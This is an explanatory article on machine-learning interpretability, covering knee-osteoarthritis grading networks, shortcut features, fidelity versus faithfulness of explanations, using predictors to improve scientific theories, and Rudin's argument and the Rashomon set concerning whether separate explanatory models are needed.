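# Separating Prediction from Explanation, and Training Models to Learn Interpretable, Task-Relevant Features

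## Predictive models, explanations and learned features

A predictive model takes an input, such as a medical image, and estimates something about it, such as how far a disease has progressed. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Anyone with the correct answers can measure how often such a model is right, but finding out why it gave a particular answer is much harder, even for the people who trained it. The field of interpretability studies this problem. A recurring dispute in the field is whether people should be able to understand the model that makes the predictions, or whether one model can predict and another explain.

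The *predictor* is the model, or the path within a larger system, whose output people use as the answer to the task. An *explainer* is a model or path meant to help people understand either the predictor or the part of the world it predicts.

### How a network learns to grade a knee

Knee osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage between the bones. Cartilage does not show on a plain X-ray, so doctors infer the damage from a narrower gap between the bones (joint space narrowing), bony spurs (osteophytes) and hardening of the bone under the cartilage (subchondral sclerosis). The Kellgren–Lawrence scale uses these signs to grade the disease from 0 to 4. *Automated Kellgren–Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes grade 0 as a healthy knee and grade 1 as a doubtful case, with possible narrowing and spurs. Grade 2 requires definite spurs, grade 3 adds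 definite narrowing and mild sclerosis, and at grade 4 all the signs are severe.

Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) note in *Knee-xRAI* that a single grade can move a patient from conservative treatment to joint injections, or change who qualifies for surgery. Yet doctors disagree about grades fairly often.

A network learns this grading by *supervised training*, which needs inputs (the X-rays) and labels (the grades experts gave them). *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on 18,376 knee images. For each image, the network outputs five probabilities, one per grade. A formula called the *loss* scores this output. The paper uses cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct grade. The loss is about 0.36 when p is 0.7 and about 2.3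 when p is 0.1.

Training consists of lowering the average loss. The network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and for each weight w the training program computes how the loss L would change if w changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Tiulpin and colleagues repeated this for 50,000 rounds, on 64 images at a time.

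A low loss on the training images proves little, since a network with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore keep some images out of training and report the network's accuracy on those, called *held-out accuracy*. Tiulpin and colleagues chose their settings on 2,957 images and ran the final test on 5,960 others, which came from a different medical study than the training images. Average accuracy over the five grades was 66.7%. They also measured agreement with the expert grades using quadratic kappa, which counts large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The network scored 0.83. The clinical studies that Tiulpin and colleagues cite for agreement between human readers found 0.56 to 0.67.

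Newer graders have somewhat higher reported accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reached 72.6% on images from their own dataset and 68.5% on an outside one, and *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Using Contrastive Learning Image Pre-Training* reports 76.9% on a different outside set. Because the test images differ, these results can't be used to rank the models. A model is also unlikely to reach 100%, because some of the labels are probably wrong. The radiologist and the orthopaedist on the 2017 team strongly disagreed with the official grade of some knees that their network had "misclassified".

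### Features that nobody chose

The *hidden layers* are between the pixels and the five probabilities. Each one takes a list of numbers x from the previous layer and computes a new list, typically h = max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are the layer's weights and the max turns every negative number into zero. They are called "hidden" only because their numbers are neither the input nor the output.

These numbers come to represent *features*, which are properties of the input that the model can use. In image networks, the first layer usually responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to larger parts of objects. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit the success of deep networks to the way each layer combines features from the previous layer into more abstract ones.

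People choose the data, the loss and the layout of the layers, but not the features. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct grade, so training will strengthen any feature that raises that probability, whether or not a doctor would recognise it or consider it relevant to arthritis.

Tiulpin and colleagues compared two networks. Their own used only two patches of each image, from the inner and outer sides of the joint, where radiologists look for spurs and narrowing. The other, ResNet-34, was a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and it used the whole joint. ResNet-34 scored 67.5% against 66.7% for their own network, and the kappa was 0.83 for both. The team then drew heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each output. The maps for their own network highlighted spurs and other signs that radiologists use, while those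 for ResNet-34 were strongest at the centre of the joint, in the surrounding fat or in the texture of the bone.

This evidence is somewhat weak because the team judged the maps by eye, the maps for ResNet-34 were coarser, and bone texture may well carry some real information about the disease. Still, if the two networks did use different features, the difference did not show in held-out accuracy.

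Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, so many chest X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain, and a network can score well by detecting the drain. Detecting the drain doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. When they tested MedCLIP, a newer medical model, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. However, they inspected five of the images labelled "no drain" in this comparison and found that three were labelled wrongly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

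Researchers call a feature like the drain a shortcut. It correlates with the labels but lacks *task relevance*, meaning it does not carry the information the task is supposed to depend on.

### A grade, and an account of the grade

Suppose a network assigns a knee grade 3, and a surgeon has to decide whether to replace the joint. The surgeon wants the grade to be right, and the network's accuracy on held-out X-rays helps estimate how likely that is. The surgeon also wants an explanation that a doctor can follow and dispute. "The gap on the inner side of the joint is half its normal width" is such an explanation, because anyone can check it by measuring the gap on the X-ray.

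*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that people want models to be interpretable when the score used in training does not reflect the real consequences of using the model. One of its examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was true in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Measuring accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals could not have revealed this problem.

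Lipton also considered an idea from European rules then under discussion, that people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision. He concluded that a useful explanation must rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they do. A claim about the width of a gap easily meets the first condition, but it is less clear what a doctor could dispute in a coloured blur over the middle of the knee.

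The word "interpretable" is itself a source of trouble, because it covers several different properties. Lipton separated three that concern how a model works:

- *Simulatability*: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and step has a meaning a person can grasp.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution.

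A model can have one of these and lack the others. Mathematicians understand well how to fit a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, but nobody can hold one with ten thousand inputs in mind. Even a short formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age. He therefore rejected the common view that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature while neural networks are not. A deep enough tree, for example, can be harder to follow than a small network.

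Lipton put *post hoc explanation* in a separate category. It explains a predictor that has already been trained without regard to being explained, and the heat map of ResNet-34 is a typical example. Its main attraction is that it leaves the predictor, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. A model is *interpretable by design* when people build or train it so that they can follow its own computation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) did this for knee X-rays. The network first estimates findings that radiologists had marked on each X-ray, such as narrowing and spurs, and then computes the grade from those estimates. Each finding is a *concept*, a property that people have a name for.

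### Agreeing on the answer and agreeing on the reason

Post hoc explanations, whether heat maps or words, can seem right and still misdescribe how a model reached its output. The later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chose the actions in a game and a second model put the first one's internal state into words. The second model learned by imitating explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound right even if they misdescribed how the first model chose.

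Checking for this takes two separate measures. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the explainer and the predictor give the same output. It applies most naturally to a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the predictor's outputs. For example, if a short list of rules gives the same grade as the network on 95 knees out of 100, its fidelity is 95%. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. If the rules use the joint gap but the network computed its grades from bone texture, the rules are unfaithful even though their fidelity is still 95%. This can happen whenever gap and texture tend to change together, as two signs of one disease often do.

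Researchers do not keep the terms "faithfulness" and "fidelity" distinct. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a measure called "output faithfulness" that compares only the outputs of the surrogate and the original model, and classifies it under fidelity.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far models' agreement on answers can diverge from their agreement on which sentences matter. They gave eleven language models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage, and recorded how strongly each model favoured yes. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. For the typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. For the effects of deleting sentences, the figure was 45%. So models that agreed on the answer often differed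 on which sentences affected it.

The contrast is weaker than it appears from those two numbers. Much of the agreement on answers comes from both models getting the question right. The gap narrows among questions with the same correct answer, and reverses among questions that both models answered correctly. None of these models was fitted to imitate another, so the result applies to surrogates only by analogy.

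Another limit of fidelity is that it compares the surrogate only with the network, not with actual outcomes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed that, for networks that predict a quantity, several surrogates that closely matched their network made worse predictions than a plain linear model fitted directly to the data.

### Two responses, and a system that uses both

One approach is to leave the predictor unchanged and use a separate model to explain its predictions, so that neither prediction nor explanation has to be compromised for the other. Another is to train the predictor itself to use features that people understand and that are relevant to the task. A system can combine both approaches, as the knee grader of Irfan and colleagues does.

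In their system, three modules measure the joint gap, grade the spurs at four sites and detect sclerosis, producing 50 numbers in total. An "audit" model, built from 300 small decision trees, grades the knee from those numbers alone, and a standard technique splits its output into a contribution from each number. The "deployed" model, whose grade the doctor receives, combines the same 50 numbers with features that a neural network learned from the image. On 1,656 held-out knees, the audit model was right 54% of the time and the deployed model 66%.

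A doctor can dispute the measurements, and will sometimes be right. The gap widths agree well with manual measurements, but the spur grades at one site are barely better than chance, and the sclerosis detector is not much better. Some of the 50 numbers are image texture statistics that few doctors would have a name for.

The audit model also provides less direct evidence about the deployed model than its name suggests. Irfan and colleagues trained it on the expert grades rather than the deployed model's outputs, so it is not a surrogate for that model, and its contributions describe its own computation. The accuracy figures alone imply that the two models give different grades on at least 12% of the knees.

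Better evidence about the deployed model comes from changing its inputs. When the team set the joint-gap numbers to zero, the share of knees the model graded correctly fell from 88% to zero for grade 4 and from 76% to 19% for grade 3. The model clearly uses those measurements for severe disease, as a doctor would. But when the team set all 50 numbers to zero, its kappa fell only from 0.84 to 0.75, so it can still do much of its grading from unnamed image features.

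## Explaining the world and explaining a model

Irfan and colleagues found that their knee-grading model stopped recognising the most severe arthritis once they set the joint-gap measurements to zero. That is evidence about how the model grades knees, but not about why cartilage wears away. Researchers have to study knees to find that out, for instance by following patients for years or testing whether a treatment slows the damage.

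Evidence for an explanation of a predictor is therefore not evidence for an explanation of the phenomenon it predicts, or vice versa. A network may answer "collapsed lung" because the X-ray shows a drain, but drains don't make lungs collapse. Doctors can be right that lost cartilage narrows the joint gap in knees even if a network grades the same knees from bone texture. Heat maps and surrogates are used to explain predictors, while scientific theories explain phenomena. Scientists can use a predictor to improve a theory without knowing how the predictor works.

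Physicists who use machine learning face the same distinction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to what scientists know about the subject. They point out that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether its constant has the measured value or is 1. In standard units, however, only the measured value fits the planets' motions.

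A network can predict something very well without having learned how it works, so studying the network may not reveal the mechanism. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews attempts to discover mechanisms this way, which have had mixed results. Researchers have found features in protein models that match known binding sites. But networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of those networks would not contain the law of gravity. Similarly, the internal patterns of models trained on gene activity reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which others.

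### Different aims at every step

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argued that many scientists confuse two uses of statistics: explanatory modelling, which tests a hypothesis about causes, and predictive modelling, which estimates the outcome for new cases. The two differ partly because theories are about things like trust or poverty, while data contain only measurements of them, such as answers to a questionnaire. Someone testing a theory cares about the measurements only as evidence about those things, whereas someone making predictions cares only about the measurements themselves.

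Shmueli followed this difference through the whole process of building a model:

| Step | Testing a causal explanation | Predicting new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Experiments, wherever possible | Sometimes everyday observations, if they are closer to the conditions of use |
| Handling missing values | An extra variable that marks missing values is poor practice | The same variable can improve predictions |
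| Choosing variables | Each needs a role in the theory | Each must be associated with the outcome and available in time |
| Choosing a method | A formula whose terms correspond to the theory | Anything accurate, including neural networks and averages of many models |
| Judging the result | Strength of the estimated relationships | Accuracy on held-out data |

One of her examples is a study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. The economists left out the number of bidders because bidders decide for themselves whether to join, so including it would have distorted the estimated effects of everything else. Someone forecasting the price before the auction opens must leave it out too, but only because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the forecaster can count the bidders so far and should use that number.

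Another example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. One of the leading teams found that information about actors and directors could explain some of what viewers did, but did not make their best models more accurate. An explanation of people's taste in films would still almost certainly include the actors.

### How a false model can predict better

There is also a mathematical reason why the two aims diverge. If a model f̂ learns from a random sample, its expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

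expected error = noise variance + bias² + variance of f̂

The noise is the variation in the outcome that the inputs can't account for. Bias is the difference between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. As Shmueli explains, explanatory modelling aims to minimise bias, because a biased model misrepresents the theory. Predictive modelling minimises the total error, and sometimes accepts more bias to reduce variance.

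Suppose that an outcome really does follow the rule

y = x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + noise

with a noise variance of 9. A researcher has 30 cases, in which x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and the average square of each is 1. The researcher fits formulas without a constant term and tests them on new outcomes for the same 30 combinations of x₁ and x₂. Each coefficient that the researcher has to estimate then adds 9/30, or 0.30, to the expected error.

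- The true model, with both terms, has an expected error of 9(1 + 2/30) = 9.60.
- The false model, which leaves out x₂, estimates one coefficient fewer but has a bias of 0.5·x₂, whose average square is 0.25. Its expected error is 9(1 + 1/30) + 0.25 = 9.55.

So the false model predicts better. The advantage is too small to notice in a single test, but it shows that a model with lower error is not necessarily truer.

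Shmueli's appendix gives the general condition. In this example, leaving out x₂ helps as long as the noise variance is greater than 0.25 times the number of cases, and 9 is greater than 7.5. The result reverses with more than 36 cases. With 100, the true model has an error of 9.18 and the false one 9.34. The result also reverses if the noise variance drops below 7.5, or if the coefficient of x₂ is above about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Correlation between x₁ and x₂ favours the false model, since x₁ can then stand in for part of x₂.

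The difference matters when someone wants to act. If x₂ is the dose of a drug, raising it by 2 raises y by 1. The false model has no term for the drug, so anyone who read it as an explanation would conclude that the drug has no effect on y.

More data removes this particular conflict because the variance shrinks, but it doesn't remove the conflict in general. Even with a million X-rays, the chest drain would still predict a collapsed lung very well without explaining it.

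### Measuring what a theory misses

A predictor that explains nothing can still help people working on a theory. Shmueli lists several uses, including as a benchmark. If the predictor does much better than the theory with the same inputs, the theory is missing something.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this into a number. They compare the theory with a naive rule and with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same inputs:

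completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

A theory that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable scores 1.

They applied it to an experiment in which 179 students looked at 50 lotteries and stated the smallest certain payment they would take instead of each one. The naive rule was that people value a lottery at its average payout, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. To estimate the best achievable error, the team used a lookup table, which simply predicts the average answer other people gave to the same lottery. Its error was 65.58. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore

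(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 ≈ 95%

Nearly all of the error of 67 comes from different people giving different answers to the same lottery. No theory can predict that variation from the lottery alone, so the error is not as poor as it looks. A later version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021), gives the figure as 92%.

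The team got a very different result with coin flips. They asked people to make up sequences of eight flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing 50–50 gives an error of 0.25. The best existing theory reached 0.2492 and the lookup table 0.2441, so the theory was only 14% complete. Better predictions for the lotteries require new information, for example about the people who answered, but the coin flips could be predicted better from the same seven flips, which contain patterns that no theory has yet described.

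A theory can have high completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore also measure how badly a theory fits made-up data. Their score is near 0 for a theory that could fit any pattern and near 1 for one that rules out almost as much as a simple baseline does. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, so its good fit there may owe a lot to flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the original measure scores only the best-fitting version of a theory, and so ignores how many other predictions the theory would have allowed.

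### Using a predictor to find a theory's mistakes

Completeness measures how much a theory misses. To find out what it misses, researchers can look at the cases that the predictor gets right and the theory gets wrong. Liang describes a study of how people play unfamiliar games, where the players in these cases were avoiding risky payoffs. The theory did not account for risk aversion. Once the researchers added it, the theory predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well on other games.

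*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) turned this into a general method. Researchers train a predictor on a large data set and fit a simple theory to the same data. They then find the inputs where the theory and the predictor disagree most, work out what those inputs have in common, add that to the theory and repeat.

The obvious alternative is to compare the theory directly with the data. The trouble is noise. Let f be the true pattern, g the theory's prediction, and y the observed outcome, which equals f plus noise of variance σ². The average squared gap between theory and data is

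E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term is the theory's real error, which is what the researchers want to find. But with many different inputs, the largest individual gaps are mostly flukes. If researchers replace y with the predictor's output f̂, the noise term disappears and the predictor's own errors take its place:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

When the last two terms add up to less than σ², the predictor is a better guide to the theory's mistakes than the data are. This should happen with enough data, since f̂ gets closer to f. Nobody can check this condition directly because f is unknown, so when the network began to predict better than the theory, the team took that as a sign that the condition held.

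The researchers tried the method on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people which of two groups a driverless car should spare. Their starting theory gave each kind of person or animal a value and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It had 22 adjustable numbers, while the network had more than 3,000.

The theory and the data differed most on a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory had predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the data for this one were almost certainly a fluke, and changing the theory to fit them would have made it worse.

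The largest gaps between theory and network were more useful. They involved people crossing illegally in front of the car, with animals crossing legally on the other side. In one dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would let the person die. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The theory added up the two penalties, whereas participants seemed to follow a simple rule that people come before animals. The team added this rule and others like it to the theory, and after four rounds its accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

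That is a small gain, and the first round revealed little that was new, because the six rules it added, such as favouring the young over the old, were contrasts that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into the dilemmas. The later rounds are more interesting because they suggested effects that the team could test on new participants. In one experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. In another, participants seemed to hold illegal crossing against a group less when it consisted only of children, and three of the four predicted differences appeared. A third experiment confirmed all of its predictions.

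The evidence for these effects comes from the participants. The researchers used the network only to decide what to investigate, and they didn't need to know how it worked.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a much more general predictor of human behaviour, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

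The team kept 10% of the participants out of training. Centaur's average loss on these participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised theories psychologists developed for the individual experiments. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised theories in all but one experiment.

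Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. One experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised theory. Another was a gambling task with three options, which none of the gambling tasks in training had. Centaur's loss there was 0.42, compared with 0.98.

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur for scientific regret minimisation. In the experiment, participants compared two products that four experts had rated, and some of the experts were more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this strategy into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In these cases,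 participants had followed the more reliable expert against the majority. So the researchers changed the formula to weigh the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties. The new formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. This is a single experiment with a fairly simple answer, but it produced a short theory about people that anyone can test without Centaur.

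Critics mostly objected to a larger claim, that Centaur is itself a model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In their reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) used Centaur as a simulated participant in experiments. They found that it predicted people's choices well, but its own behaviour differed systematically from theirs. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations on three tasks and reported human-like results.

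Part of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the two tests. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, it is given that person's earlier choices. When it simulates a participant, it has only its own earlier choices, so its mistakes can build up. The memory result is strong evidence that Centaur does not work the way a mind does. It is weaker evidence against using Centaur to find gaps in theories, which only requires accurate predictions in the experiment under study. But Centaur's accuracy could come from a quirk of the data, which researchers could then write into their theory. New experiments, like those Agrawal and colleagues ran, can catch this error.

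### The case for joining the two aims

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) argues that social scientists have kept the two aims too far apart. According to the paper, researchers who look for causes often show that an effect exists without asking how well it predicts what people do. Researchers who build predictors usually test them under the conditions in which they collected the data, so the tests don't show whether the predictions hold when conditions change. Hofman and colleagues call for more "integrative modelling", which uses knowledge of causes to predict outcomes in new situations, including after someone intervenes. Griffiths, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who had also worked on the methods described above, were among the coauthors.

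The Lucas critique is a well-known version of this worry in economics. It holds that a model based on past behaviour can fail once a government acts on it, because people adapt to the new policy. In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) counts this among the main limits of purely predictive work. Posner and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should build models out of reusable mechanisms from the start, since training for prediction alone doesn't reliably produce them.

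Evidence is mixed on whether theories predict better than flexible algorithms under new conditions. Liang describes a comparison of models of risky choice in which flexible algorithms predicted better within a data set, but worse when trained on one data set and tested on another. The economic theory predicted better precisely when the new data contained different lotteries. Centaur's results point the other way, since the specialised theory failed to generalise in the three-option gambling task. However, Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, and the algorithms in the other comparison had much narrower training, so breadth of data may matter as much as having a theory.

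None of this requires one model to both predict and explain. Hofman and colleagues ask for a harder test, and researchers can apply it to a theory they have improved with the help of a separate predictive model. Shmueli wanted researchers to report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts, whichever was their goal.

### What connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world directly from a neural network that nobody can follow, without needing a separate theory. She says the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's complexity.

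Simple models can have this problem too. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has only a few rules, and anyone can follow how mild preferences about neighbours lead to divided cities. But the model's simplicity doesn't show whether real cities became divided this way. Sullivan considers a network that detects skin cancer from photographs. Its calculations are opaque, but it can add to doctors' understanding because they already have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. She contrasts it with a network built to detect sexual orientation from faces. Little independent evidence connected facial features to sexual orientation, and the network might have been picking up on grooming or the style of the photographs.

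Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, object that not understanding the network itself limits what people can learn from it. Sullivan does accept that people need a rough idea of what a model is responding to, and the knee graders show why even this can be hard to get. If a network grades arthritis partly from bone texture, doctors could study whether texture changes early in the disease and perhaps learn something new about it. But someone first has to establish that the network is using texture, which requires an explanation of the network.

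## The argument for using two models

One way to find out what a network is using is to build a second model for that purpose and leave the first one alone. The argument for dividing the work in this way has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge predictions and explanations by different criteria.
2. Requiring one model to meet both sets of criteria costs accuracy, at least on some tasks.
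3. A second model can give a true enough account of the predictor, or of the part of the world it predicts.
4. People can use that account.

Therefore, one model should predict and another should explain.

If premise 2 is false, one model can both predict and explain, so the second is unnecessary. If premise 3 or 4 is false, people get accurate predictions with an explanation that is wrong or that they can't use. Premises 3 and 4 need to be examined separately because they depend on how particular explainers perform and what people do with the results. Premises 1 and 2 concern whether there is any reason to divide the work.

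### The separate explanatory model

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. It starts from the possibility that AI will produce and check results so reliably that nobody needs to understand them to correct mistakes. People would still want understanding for other reasons, such as deciding which goals to pursue, governing together or satisfying their curiosity. The paper proposes five design patterns (reusable solutions to recurring design problems), including the "separate explanatory model".

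A predictor may be too complex for the people who need to understand it, but restricting it to an easily understood method might make it worse at its task. Designers can instead keep the complex predictor and maintain a simpler model beside it, stating what the simpler model covers, what it assumes and what evidence supports it. People can then use the simpler model to explore how the output would change if the inputs were different.

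The checks depend on what the simpler model is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the predictor, designers compare the two models' outputs over a stated range of cases, set a limit on acceptable disagreement and disclose where the simpler model is unreliable. This comparison measures only how closely the outputs agree (fidelity), so it can't show that the simpler model reflects how the predictor reaches its outputs (faithfulness). If the simpler model is meant to explain the world, designers need independent evidence, because agreement with a predictor does not establish a mechanism.

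Zhu and colleagues list three drawbacks. Designers have to validate the second model, they have to update it when the predictor changes, and people may mistake the second model's simple account for a causal mechanism. They also concede that an interpretable predictor is preferable when it can meet both sets of requirements. The pattern is therefore a fallback for tasks where premise 2 is true.

The paper offers little evidence that the pattern works. It cites existing tools such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, but these show only that people build such explainers. Its two use cases, about an energy storage material and a community's energy investments, are hypothetical, and neither needs a separate explanatory model.

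### Equally accurate models can need different explanations

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released competition data with 23 facts about each person's credit history and whether they defaulted on a loan. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on these data, then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased.

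| Model | Test accuracy | Scrambling the external risk estimate | Scrambling recent credit inquiries | Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by at most 1.5 percentage points, less than the variation between test sets. But logistic regression depends heavily on the share of credit in use, while the additive model is just as accurate without it. A correct explanation of one model would therefore be false for the other, and comparing their accuracies would not reveal this. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations by whether they differ when two models reach similar predictions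 by different mechanisms.

An explanation also has to suit its reader, which accuracy does not measure. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score an explanation by how well they can rebuild a model's predictions from it. They point out that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to its reader.

Still, premise 1 supports dividing the work between two models only if meeting one criterion gets in the way of meeting the other, which is premise 2. Having two criteria isn't enough by itself, because one model might meet both, just as one bridge can be both strong and affordable.

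### Rudin's case against a trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of premise 2. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that black boxes often have no significant advantage on *tabular data*, which come in rows and columns, when the columns are meaningful things like age or income.

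This is compatible with premise 2, which is only that interpretable models perform worse on some tasks. But Rudin also reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. If she is right, premise 2 is true mainly for low-stakes tasks.

The FICO competition is one of Rudin's main examples because the organisers assumed that the trade-off existed. They told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted the two-layer additive model in the table, which computes scores for groups of related features and combines them. The model won a prize and was 73.8% accurate, compared with 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network.

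Even simpler models did about as well. Rudin and colleagues show a decision tree that uses a few yes-or-no questions to sort every applicant into one of seven groups. It is right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a computer found it in about eight seconds. Another model adds up points for 11 features and is right 72.3% of the time. Rudin gives a similar example from criminal justice, where a list of three rules predicted reoffending as well as a secret commercial score.

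Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed data set understate the value of interpretable models. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But engineers could follow the simpler models, which helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This account covers one project and has no controlled comparison, but it describes a benefit that standard benchmarks don't measure. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports a related result in language models, where equipping a model to explain itself improved its accuracy on both data sets tested.

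Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Zhu and colleagues' concession supports a similar position. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often such a model exists.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these results begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in some class F whose loss L is within a small tolerance ε of the best model's loss:

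R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee this, and a small example shows the reasoning.

Suppose that a model gives every loan applicant the same probability of default, and that only multiples of 0.1 count as simple. Every possible model is then within 0.05 of a simple one. If all probabilities from 0.42 to 0.68 fit the data well enough, this range has room for two separate intervals of width 0.1, each of which must contain a simple model. The simple models in this range are 0.5 and 0.6. If only the probabilities from 0.43 to 0.47 fit well enough, the range is too narrow to hold such an interval, and none of the good models is simple.

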